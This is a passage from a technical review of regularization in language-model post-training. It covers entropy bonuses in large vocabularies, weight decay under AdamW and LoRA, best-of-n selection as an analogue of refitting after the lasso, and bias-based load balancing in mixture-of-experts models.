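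Length pressure during training is a possible cause, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone to check this. Preferences in the reward model or large amounts of code in the training data could have similar effects. The method adds some uncertainty because machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. Translation is probably not the whole explanation, since text from the smaller Llama models changed much less.

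In the open Olmo family, the differences grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model. This suggests that later training is a cause, but those stages change many things besides length. The trend can also reverse, as when Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to reading difficulty.

### A larger test

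The easiest way to follow up the confidence result would be to ask the unpenalised models to answer briefly. If their accuracy on TriviaQA also fell, brevity itself would explain much of the loss. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be something the model learned from the penalty. Counting refusals would also require no new training.

New runs could compare an ordinary length penalty with one that exempts a limited number of caveats, as in *ClaimDiff-RL*. If confidence rises because the length penalty discourages hedging, it should rise less under the second penalty at the same average length. The runs should also use several reward models, including one that doesn't favour confident answers, and policies large enough to resemble those in use. Four seeds are too few for an effect that varies this much. Halving the width of the accuracy interval would take about 16 runs per setting.

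A larger test of grammar would involve training a model on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding, where sentence structure is incidental, and then measuring how quickly and accurately people understand its explanations. It would also need to vary how predictable the words after an optional "that" are, to check whether the model drops "that" only where readers don't need it. This would make its writing more concise with little loss, whereas always dropping "that" would remove a distinction that people use.

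## Entropy bonuses in very large vocabularies

In the grammar experiment, models trained with no penalty could settle by chance on one of two equally good constructions. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a policy in this way because it can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. If the policy never samples the best answers, training reinforces the best of those it does sample, and the policy may stop producing anything else. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, gives the example of a language model that gets stuck on wrong answers in the correct format.

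The classic remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds α × entropy to the objective. A policy that always makes the same choice has zero entropy and gets no bonus, so the term in effect penalises certainty. The bonus has worked well for robots and games, where a policy often chooses among a handful of actions. A language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens at every step, and with that many options the same bonus can favour a policy that is mostly wrong.

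### The optimum for a single choice

Suppose a policy picks one of N tokens, and token i earns the reward rᵢ. The objective is

sum over i of πᵢrᵢ − α × sum over i of πᵢ log πᵢ

By the same reasoning as for preference matching, rᵢ − α log πᵢ − α must have the same value for every token at the best policy. Solving for πᵢ gives a formula called the softmax:

πᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / sum over j of exp(rⱼ/α)

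An entropy bonus pulls a language model towards choosing tokens uniformly at random. A KL penalty also contains an entropy term, and it has the same optimum if its reference policy gives every token equal probability.

Suppose the one correct token has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. With α = 0.1, the correct token has a weight of exp(10), or about 22,026, and each wrong token has a weight of 1.

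| Number of tokens | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22,026 / 22,035 = 99.96% |
| 100,000 | 22,026 / 122,025 = 18% |

Each wrong token in the large vocabulary gets less than a thousandth of a percent of the probability, but there are 99,999 of them. Better training would not help, because this result maximizes the objective. A policy that is always right scores 1, while one that picks uniformly at random from 100,000 tokens scores 0.1 × log(100,000), or 1.15. With ten tokens, the random policy scores only 0.33.

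The bias shrinks when more tokens are right. In the large vocabulary, 5 right tokens would together get 52 percent of the probability, and 15 would get 77 percent. Shen saw a similar pattern in a toy test with 100,000 actions, where an ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were right but not when 5 or fewer were.

For a single choice, a smaller coefficient solves the problem. Halving α to 0.05 gives the right token 99.98 percent of the probability, even among 100,000 tokens. A large vocabulary causes the most distortion when sequences are also long.

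### Long answers

The reward is given once for a correct answer, but a bonus can be added for every token in it. Suppose that exactly one answer of 1,000 tokens is right and that the code sums the bonus over tokens. Then α must be below 1/(1,000 × log 100,000), or about 0.00009, for the right answer to get even half of the probability. Real problems have many right answers, which relaxes this limit. Shen's general bound on the reward lost to the bonus also grows with the maximum length times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but it can be far larger than the actual loss. In the ten-token example, the bound is 0.23 and the actual loss is 0.0004.

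Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, describe how small errors add up. If unsuitable tokens have a total probability of ε at each step, the chance of avoiding them all in an answer of T tokens is

(1 − ε)^T

Suppose 150,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a hundred million. Then ε, the total probability of sampling an unsuitable token at each step, is 0.0015, and 86 percent of 100-token answers contain none of them. That falls to 22 percent at 1,000 tokens and to less than one in 100,000 at 8,000. The formula assumes that a single unsuitable token ruins an answer, which is too strict for models that can correct their mistakes.

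Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with different values of the coefficient α and different maximum answer lengths. With short limits (512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown), coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. On MATH, every coefficient reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points even at 32 tokens, and at 512 tokens it lowered accuracy from 64 percent to zero.

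A mild bonus did much less harm. With α = 0.001 and the longest limits, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 56.6 percent on MATH and from 64.1 to 63.2 percent on Countdown. A 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on both. The benefit of a mild bonus seems to fade as answers get longer, but these losses are small enough to be chance differences between training runs.

A slightly larger coefficient can still ruin training. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus averaged over tokens. With a coefficient of α = 0.005, entropy exploded within 40 steps. The model became almost equally likely to begin its answer with any token in the vocabulary, and its answers turned into gibberish. With α = 0.001, entropy did not explode, but the bonus barely affected it, and the policy still narrowed early.

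The exact optimum doesn't explain this explosion, because averaging over tokens removes the dependence on length, and the right answer in the earlier example would keep most of the probability at any α below about 0.087. Jiang and colleagues suspect a chain reaction in which one uncertain token makes the next more uncertain. The way GRPO-type methods compute advantages probably contributes. Once every answer in a group is gibberish, all advantages are zero, and nothing counteracts the bonus, which acts on the whole vocabulary at every position. These runs also had no KL penalty to pull the policy back.

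### Clamped and restricted bonuses

All three studies propose computing the bonus over a smaller set of tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent. Shen's figures are averages over six mathematics tests, and those of Jiang and colleagues over five.

| Study and model | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
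| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, 7B, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, 7B, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

The ordinary bonus changed accuracy by less than one point in every row. The restricted versions raised it by about one to three points, though in each case the researchers were testing their own method.

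Shen's clamped bonus drops the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary at each position, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and computes entropy from those. The method beat both baselines at every clamping level Shen tried. However, it still keeps roughly 100,000 of 150,000 tokens, and in the single-choice example such a cut would raise the right token's share only from 13 to 18 percent, so vocabulary size alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

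Shen also adjusts α during training, raising it when entropy falls below a target range and lowering it when entropy rises above that range. With a constant α, accuracy was similar, but entropy rose sharply midway through training and the answers became longer and more repetitive. An entropy bonus can therefore distort answer length too. Shen reports scores from the checkpoint that did best on the tests themselves, which makes small differences less reliable.

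Jiang and colleagues apply the entropy bonus only at the most uncertain positions, which often hold words such as "Once" or "Then" that begin a new step. At each of these positions, they include only the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. They also replace the open-ended reward for entropy with a penalty on the squared difference between entropy and its value at the start of training.

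Removing the fixed target lowered average accuracy the most, from 46.1 to 30.6 percent, because entropy grew uncontrollably even at α = 0.0001. Removing either restriction lowered it to 43.1 or 44.0 percent. One possible reason for the entropy growth is that the set of likely tokens depends on the current policy. As the policy becomes less certain, it takes more tokens to reach the chosen total probability, so the bonus spreads to more of the vocabulary.

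Huang and colleagues tried two sets: the two most likely tokens, and the smallest set with a total probability of at least 99 percent. In the 99 percent version, the bonus switches off wherever a single token already has that much probability. The top-two version has no such cutoff, and during training on Countdown, the average probability of the most likely token dropped to about 0.67 with this version, compared with about 0.99 without a bonus.

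Accuracy on Countdown was lower with larger sets. It fell from 66.3 to 65.0 percent when the set grew from two tokens to ten, and from 67.0 to 65.7 percent when the set's total probability rose from 99 to 99.9 percent. This supports the idea that the harm comes from unlikely tokens. But Huang and colleagues also multiply the bonus by a factor that is larger for small sets, so set size was not the only difference.

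### The case for keeping some entropy

Omitting the bonus also has risks. For a softmax policy, Shen proves that the gradient of the average reward is at most twice the policy's entropy, so learning slows to a halt as entropy approaches zero. In one of Shen's experiments, ordinary GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test scores levelled off at about the same time. The version with the adaptive, clamped bonus kept its entropy and continued to improve.

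*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) makes a different argument, about stability. Xu proves that an entropy bonus always smooths the policy's response to reward, but also makes the policy more random. For example, if two answers have equal rewards and a small change to the reward model gives one of them 0.01 more, the best policy without a bonus will give that answer every time. With α = 0.1, it will do so 52.5 percent of the time.

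The benefit requires a fairly large α. At 0.001, a typical value in the experiments above, the favoured answer gets 99.995 percent of the probability, almost as abrupt a jump as with no bonus. Xu's proof also assumes that later rewards count for less than earlier ones, whereas Yang and colleagues note that language model training commonly weights them equally. A coefficient small enough to be safe in a large vocabulary may therefore provide little of this stability.

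### Constraints and changed clipping

A constraint sets a minimum level of entropy instead of rewarding every increase. Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Entropy Regularizing Activation* that a bonus interferes with the main objective, while a constraint leaves training free to maximise reward.

The single-choice example shows the advantage. Suppose the policy must have an entropy of at least 0.1. With ten tokens, the best policy puts about 1.3 percent of its probability on wrong tokens. With 100,000 tokens, it puts only about 0.6 percent on them, because spreading probability over more tokens produces more entropy. A fixed floor therefore does not become more harmful as the vocabulary grows. A floor at every position would still ruin long answers. At an error rate of 0.6 percent per token, fewer than one in 200 answers of 1,000 tokens would be free of errors.

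Kang and colleagues avoid this by measuring entropy only over the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each answer. If the average entropy of these tokens is too low, the update for answers with a positive advantage is computed as if the policy were more certain than it is, which pushes training towards less certainty. The policy that generates the answers stays unchanged.

Another approach changes the clipping in GRPO. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside a set range in one update, typically 0.8 to 1.2 times its previous value. The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens, since a token at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent can reach 100. Clip-Higher raises this limit, for example to 1.28. Clip-Cov leaves out of the update some of the tokens that have both high probability and high advantage, because updates on these reduce entropy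 most. KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on such tokens. None of these methods rewards entropy directly, so they do not pull the policy towards the unlikely end of the vocabulary.

Two of the studies tested several methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used different training data and tests, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| Method | Jiang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No added entropy control | 44.2% | 45.7% |
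| Ordinary bonus | 44.5% | not tested |
| Clip-Cov | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| KL-Cov | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| The study's own method | 46.1% | 50.2% |

Clip-Cov did worse than the baseline in both studies, and KL-Cov did slightly better. Huang and colleagues found a larger gain from KL-Cov on their small model, where it nearly matched their restricted bonus on MATH (58.2 against 58.3 percent). Jiang and colleagues used the higher clipping limit in all their Qwen runs, including the baseline, which may be one reason an ordinary bonus added so little.

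Recent results suggest that language models often don't need an explicit entropy bonus. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, training without a bonus beat training with an ordinary one in four of six comparisons, mostly by small margins. In a 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues cite strong results both with and without explicit bonuses and conclude that their importance depends heavily on context. This is evidence against using a bonus by default, but a run without one may still control entropy by other means, such as clipping.

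### Entropy and diversity

Even a well-controlled entropy can be the wrong thing to preserve. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, the model predicts an average result and the sampler adds noise whose strength is fixed in advance. The entropy of the step depends only on that noise, so it stays constant even as training changes the predictions.

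The images nevertheless became more alike. Tan and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.dev against a model of human preferences, then made 100 images for each of 85 prompts. They used features from a separate image-recognition network to compute the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different images in a set.

| Training | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.14 |
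| No bonus | 2.82 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 2.74 |
| Clip-Higher | 3.01 |
| Bonus for visual variety, weaker | 4.10 |
| Bonus for visual variety, stronger | 6.41 |

The ordinary bonus did not help because the entropy is constant, so training cannot increase it. The bonuses in the last two rows reward differences between the preference model's representations of the images. Compared with training without a bonus, the weaker version improved five of six quality scores. The stronger version produced more variety than the original model but lowered five of the six scores.

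In a language model, entropy does change during training, so the gap is less extreme, but it still exists because entropy counts differences in wording as fully as differences in substance. Suppose one model always solves a problem the same way but chooses evenly between two synonyms at 100 places. Its entropy is 100 × log 2, or about 69. Another model chooses evenly between two different proofs, each worded in only one way. Its entropy is 0.69, even though it offers the kind of variety that helps when the first approach fails. GX-Chen and colleagues saw variety in wording diverge from variety in meaning in this way during training. Yang and colleagues warn that most exploration methods work on individual tokens and can produce many versions of one strategy. A bonus for different strategies would need a way to recognise when two answers use the same strategy, which is harder for a proof than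 for a picture.

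## Weight decay in fine-tuning and RLHF

Weight decay acts directly on a model's parameters, whereas length, KL and entropy penalties depend on what the model writes or how it spreads its probability. At every training step, weight decay multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep offsetting this shrinkage. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already hold what the model learned in pretraining, so shrinking them towards zero also moves them away from the reference model's weights.

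### Weight decay and the L2 penalty

An L2 penalty, the same as the ridge penalty in the section on the lasso, adds (c/2) × (sum of squared weights) to the loss. For a single weight w, its gradient is cw. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

new w = w − η(g + cw) = (1 − ηc)w − ηg

where g is the gradient of the original loss. The penalty therefore does exactly what weight decay does. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two differ under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, and if the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull as well.

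If two weights both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, an L2 penalty with c = 0.01 adds 0.01 to each gradient. Adam then divides each gradient by its typical size, so the penalty's pull is about 0.001 on the first weight and 0.1 on the second, and the weight with the larger gradients hardly shrinks. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately from the gradient and shrinks both weights by the same proportion. In their image-classification experiments, this lowered test error by 15 percent relative to Adam with an L2 penalty.

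Implementations define the weight decay coefficient λ differently. Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm does not multiply it by the base learning rate, so a value of 0.1 could remove a tenth of every weight at each step. Common software instead multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) analyse this version in *Rotational Equilibrium*, and the calculations below use it.

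### How far decay moves the weights

If nothing else changed the weights, T steps would multiply them by

(1 − ηλ)^T, or about exp(−ηλT)

The table uses λ = 0.1.

| Learning rate | Steps | Total shrinkage | Steps needed to halve the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.01% | 6.9 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 1.0% | 690,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 9.5% | 69,000 |

Full-parameter reinforcement learning tends to resemble the first row. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes runs of 140 training steps, with a learning rate that falls from a peak of 10⁻⁶ along a cosine curve. Its batch sizes suggest eight updates per step, or 1,120 in all. A weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights in such a run by about 0.006 percent.

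Rounding can remove even that shrinkage when weights are stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format used in many training runs. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), neighbouring values in this format differ by roughly 1/128 of the weight, so a change below about 1/256, or 0.4 percent, rounds back to the old value. Even in the table's last row, one decay step changes a weight by only 0.001 percent. If the code stores weights only in bfloat16 and applies decay as a separate multiplication, no number of steps will shrink them. The 9.5 percent shrinkage therefore requires either a more precise master copy of the weights or random rounding. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) describes random rounding as preserving small updates on average.

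Even with a higher-precision master copy of the weights, decay doesn't matter in a short RL run, because the model that generates the answers is often a copy rounded to bfloat16. The master weights start exactly at bfloat16 values, so shrinking them by a total of 0.01 percent would not, by itself, change any weight in the rounded copy.

### Layers followed by normalisation

Even a large shrinkage may leave a network's output the same. A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size. If all the weights feeding into it shrink by 10 percent, the normalisation undoes the change. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that an L2 penalty on such weights doesn't make the learned function any simpler. It changes how fast the function learns, because an update of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one.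 The effective learning rate is

- η / (length of w)² for plain gradient descent
- η / (length of w) for Adam

A 9.5 percent shrinkage thus raises the effective rate by about 22 percent under plain gradient descent and by about 10.5 percent under Adam.

Van Laarhoven tested this on a small image classifier. Different combinations of learning rate and penalty gave roughly the same test error when their predicted effective rates matched. When he reset the weights to length one after every update, the penalty's strength barely mattered, except at very large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that without decay, the effective rate in one such network fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data. Changes in the effective rate explained nearly all of decay's benefit to accuracy on new images. For more recent architectures, *Demystifying Manifold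 Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) cites work by D'Angelo and colleagues that also attributes the benefit mainly to this insensitivity to scale.

In a long training run, the weights settle at a length where the growth from noisy updates balances the decay. Kosson and colleagues' formulas imply that this takes on the order of 1/(2ηλ) steps. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.003, which is realistic for pretraining a small model, that is about 1,700 steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it is 5 million, so a typical RL run ends long before decay has much effect on the effective learning rate.

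Normalisation does not protect every part of a language model. In attention, the model scores a query vector against a key vector, and the score determines how much one token draws on another. If the query and key matrices each shrink by 9.5 percent, the scores shrink by 18 percent, unless the model normalises queries and keys separately. A token whose score is 4 points above another's then gets about 26 times as much attention as the other, instead of 55 times.

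Weight decay can also change token probabilities by shrinking the output layer, which computes them from the final activations. Shrinking this layer by 9.5 percent has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.105. In a choice between two tokens, a probability of 90 percent falls to 88. These figures show the effect of decay alone. In actual training, the gradient would counteract these changes wherever they increased the loss. Because the output layer's scale affects the probabilities, AdamC, a version of AdamW with corrected weight decay discussed in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), treats every linear layer except the output layer as normalised.

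### A derivation for reward models

A reward model usually ends in a linear layer too:

reward = w · h

where h is the vector of final activations for an answer and w is a vector of learned weights. What follows is a derivation, as no experiment appears to have measured how decay on this layer affects reward scale.

If decay multiplies w by 0.905 and h stays the same, every difference in reward shrinks by 9.5 percent. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so tests that only count correct rankings would show no effect. But training a policy on these rewards would have the same effect as raising β by about 10.5 percent.

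If training runs until the loss and the penalty balance, the result also depends on the data. Suppose h records a single feature, and an answer with this feature wins a share p of comparisons against answers without it. Minimising the usual preference loss plus (c/2)w² gives

p − 1/(1 + e^(−w)) = cw

For p = 0.6, the weight is 0.405 without a penalty and about 0.29 with c = 0.1. With the penalty, the reward model predicts a 57/43 split instead of 60/40. If the feature wins every comparison, w grows forever without a penalty but stops at about 1.63 with c = 0.1. The penalty shrinks some weights by a larger proportion than others, so it could also change the ranking of answers that differ in several features.

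Common settings are far from this balance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.001. At the full learning rate, decay shrinks the weights by one part in 100 million per step, so 10,000 steps would shrink them by 0.01 percent.

Decay is more likely to matter in a small reward model that trains quickly. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) fitted a linear safety reward to about 20 features per type of request, such as the probability that a refusal is judgmental. They used a decay of 0.05, the largest value that did not raise the test error. They added this safety reward to an existing, fixed helpfulness reward, so shrinking the safety weights makes safety count for less relative to helpfulness, which can change which answer scores highest.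 Choosing the decay by test error guards against ranking mistakes on the test data, but it does not determine how large the safety reward should be.

### Adapters reverse the direction

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of changing all the weights. They freeze each pretrained matrix W₀ and learn a change to it, which they write as the product of two much smaller matrices:

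W = W₀ + BA

Decay now acts only on A and B. As these shrink, BA approaches zero and W returns to W₀, so the same decay setting that pulls a model away from its reference in full fine-tuning pulls an adapter back towards it. The pull is also stronger than the table suggests, because both factors shrink. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps would remove about 18 percent of the learned change if the gradient did not maintain it.

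Splitting the change into two factors also alters the form of the penalty. In the simplest case, the change is a single number s = b × a. Under plain gradient descent, decay on the factors amounts to a penalty proportional to ½(a² + b²). For a given positive s, this expression is smallest when a and b both equal √s, where it equals s. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to the change, like the lasso's, whereas the penalty on an ordinary weight grows with the square of the weight. Given enough time, decay on an adapter could remove weak changes and shrink strong ones. This holds only loosely for AdamW, and most runs are probably too short for decay to remove much.

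The weights' distance from W₀ does not determine the KL divergence from the reference policy, because a small change in the weights can alter the answers a lot and a large one may hardly affect them.

### Two experiments on forgetting

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of the two directions in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained transformers with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial language whose grammar has several rules for expanding each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules.

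Without regularization, the models soon stopped using the deleted rules but could still interpret them in a prompt, an ability they lost only after far more training. Luo and colleagues attribute this slow loss to random noise in the updates, which gradually moves the weights away from their pretrained values. The effect of the learning rate η supports this explanation. A steady push should move the weights a given distance in a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while random noise should take a number proportional to 1/η². The time to lose the behaviour scaled as 1/η, and the time to lose the internal representations scaled as 1/η².

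The researchers then added one of two pulls, each separate from the Adam update:

- towards zero: new w = w − ηλw
- towards the pretrained value w₀: new w = w − ηλ(w − w₀)

Neither ordinary weight decay nor a pull towards the pretrained weights changed how quickly the models stopped using the deleted rules. With ordinary decay, the representations of those rules disappeared after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, unless noise alone would have destroyed them sooner. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights preserved them for the whole run, up to 10 million steps. By the definition in the first section, ordinary decay distorted an untargeted quantity, namely knowledge that the fine-tuning data no longer used.

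At this experiment's learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 0.1 would take about 100,000 steps to have this effect. At the RL learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it would take 10 million steps, which is 10,000 times the length of a 1,000-step run. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on small models, and RL may produce different noise.

Whether forgetting is harmful depends on what the model forgets. A developer who wants to keep general skills should prefer the pull towards the pretrained weights, but the same pull could be a drawback when removing a dangerous skill, because the model may retain the skill without displaying it. In a test with one random seed, Luo and colleagues retrained models on the full grammar. Models that had stopped using the deleted rules but still represented them relearned most levels of the grammar faster than a new model learned them. Most of this advantage disappeared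 once the models no longer represented the rules.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measured how weight decay affects performance on the new task. They trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on a small amount of mathematics, code or instructions. Changing the weight decay had only a small and noisy effect on the loss. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to navigate websites, tuning the decay improved results by less than 2 percent, while mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percent.

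The experiment on the small models is a weak test of decay during fine-tuning. The new data filled only about 32 of 1,024 steps, at the end, when the learning rate was falling to zero. The decay of 0.1 that Kotha and Liang chose would shrink the weights by about a quarter over the whole run but by less than 0.2 percent during those last steps.

Kotha and Liang had reason to expect more from regularization, because a well-chosen ridge penalty beat mixing in old data by a wide margin in a toy regression. They call weight decay the natural counterpart of that penalty and conclude that fine-tuning needs a different kind of regularization. Part of the discrepancy may be explained by where each penalty pulls the weights. Their toy model first fits the pretraining data and then fits only the remaining errors, so its ridge penalty pulls towards the pretrained solution, while weight decay pulls towards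 zero.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that models pretrained with more weight decay gained more from fine-tuning. After pretraining, some of them performed worse than models trained with less decay, but after fine-tuning they performed better. A developer therefore can't judge the decay used in pretraining from the base model's loss alone. The results concern decay during pretraining, so they don't support adding more of it during fine-tuning.

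### Direct evidence from reinforcement learning

There is very little direct evidence on weight decay in RLHF or RLVR. Training recipes tend to list a single value. *Rebellious Student* (2026), for example, compares several settings of its own method but reports only one weight decay value, 0.01. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary weight decay alone in a reinforcement learning run.

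For full-parameter training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the arithmetic is a reasonable substitute for an experiment. Changing λ from 0 to 0.1 moves the weights so little over 1,000 steps that random differences between runs would probably hide any effect. The arithmetic is a poorer guide to long adapter runs at high learning rates, where decay could noticeably weaken what the model learns. In those runs, decay also pulls in the same general direction as the KL penalty, so a team that tunes β with decay left at its default may attribute to the KL penalty some restraint that comes from decay. Training the same adapter with λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, and comparing reward and KL divergence, would show how much decay contributes.

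## Ways to separate selection from magnitude in alignment training

Statisticians can undo the lasso's shrinkage by keeping the variables it selected and re-estimating their coefficients without the penalty. This works because whether a variable is in the model is separate from how large its coefficient is. In alignment training, an answer has only a probability, which serves as both its selection and its magnitude, and the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1.

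Suppose a reference policy gives three answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a developer wants only to rule out the third. Removing it and rescaling the others to sum to 100 percent raises them to 62.5 and 37.5 percent. Selection therefore cannot be fully separated from magnitude in a policy. A method can at most preserve the ratios among the answers it keeps, here 5 to 3, and even that is difficult in a neural network because all answers share the same parameters.

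Training can still partly separate selection from magnitude. Slocum and colleagues, for example, give entropy and cross-entropy separate coefficients, and several other designs change how training selects answers or when a penalty applies.

### Best-of-n selection followed by supervised training

The approach closest to the lasso refit samples n answers to each prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The model is then trained on the kept answers with ordinary supervised learning and no penalty. *MINT* (2026) lists several such methods, including RAFT and ReST, which fine-tune on the highest-scoring samples, and BOND, which trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution with a single sample.

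Ranking doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which response ranks first. Under a KL penalty, the same change would act like dividing β by that constant.

However, n now sets the sharpness. If the reference policy is split evenly between answers a and b, and the reward model prefers a, then b is selected only when all n samples are b. With n = 4, that happens 6.25 percent of the time. The split is about 94/6 whether 51 or 99 percent of people prefer a, because ranking discards the strength of a preference along with the scale. Reproducing a 60/40 preference would require an n of about 1.3.

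The distance from the reference policy also depends on n. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that the ranks of single samples are spread evenly. The rank of the best of n samples then has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is log n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers often treated this expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound:

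KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The bound is close to the true divergence when the n samples are almost always different texts. With only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, but the bound keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the winner beats a fresh sample from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same reward model.

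| n | Highest possible win rate | Upper bound on KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 |

These small divergences can hide how much of the reference policy's output the selected policy has dropped. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n for forward KL. For n = 16 this is 12.2, because the selected policy almost never gives the low-ranked answers that the reference policy still produces.

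Repeating the procedure sharpens the policy further. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of this training makes a model only as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting model. If the supervised step copies the winners exactly, three rounds with n = 4 are equivalent to one round with n = 64.

A large n also favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. If 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score will be about 1.8 too high on average. Refitting the variables a lasso selected on the same data used to select them causes a similar overestimate. Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-n is optimal for win rate if n is well chosen and the reward model usually ranks pairs of answers correctly. They also proved that with a large n, it can still exploit the reward model's errors.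 They therefore add a regularizer that discourages straying too far from the reference policy, and prove that performance then does not decline as n grows.

Selecting examples before training can still distort a property that correlates with the selection criterion. Suppose half of a model's correct answers contain a caveat, and a length filter removes 80 percent of those with a caveat but only 20 percent of those without. The share with a caveat then falls from 50 to 20 percent. Supervised training on the remaining answers will teach the model to include caveats at that lower rate, even though the training loss contains no length penalty.

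### A bias that affects only the choice of expert

Mixture-of-experts models allow a cleaner split because they already separate selection from magnitude. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the k highest-scoring ones and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them are underused.

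The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss proportional to

sum over experts of fᵢ × Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is its average score. The share is a count, which has no useful gradient, so training can reduce this loss only by changing the scores. Those scores also weight the experts' outputs, so a penalty on selection distorts magnitude.

Microsoft's *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes an extreme case, a model that uses one of 96 experts per token. In its lowest layer, the load-balancing loss came close to its ideal minimum even though the busiest expert received nearly three times its fair share of tokens and the least busy received almost none. The router had equalized the experts' average scores, Pᵢ, instead of their shares of tokens. When every Pᵢ is the same, the loss has the same value however the tokens are divided.

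Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced the load-balancing loss with a bias for each expert. The layer picks the experts with the highest score plus bias, but weights their outputs by the scores alone. After each batch, the bias falls by a fixed step for every overloaded expert and rises by the same step for every underloaded one. For example, suppose a layer uses two of three experts, their scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.55, and the second has a bias of −0.1 while the others have none. The second expert's total is 0.5, so the layer uses the first and third, and it still weights the third's output by 0.55.

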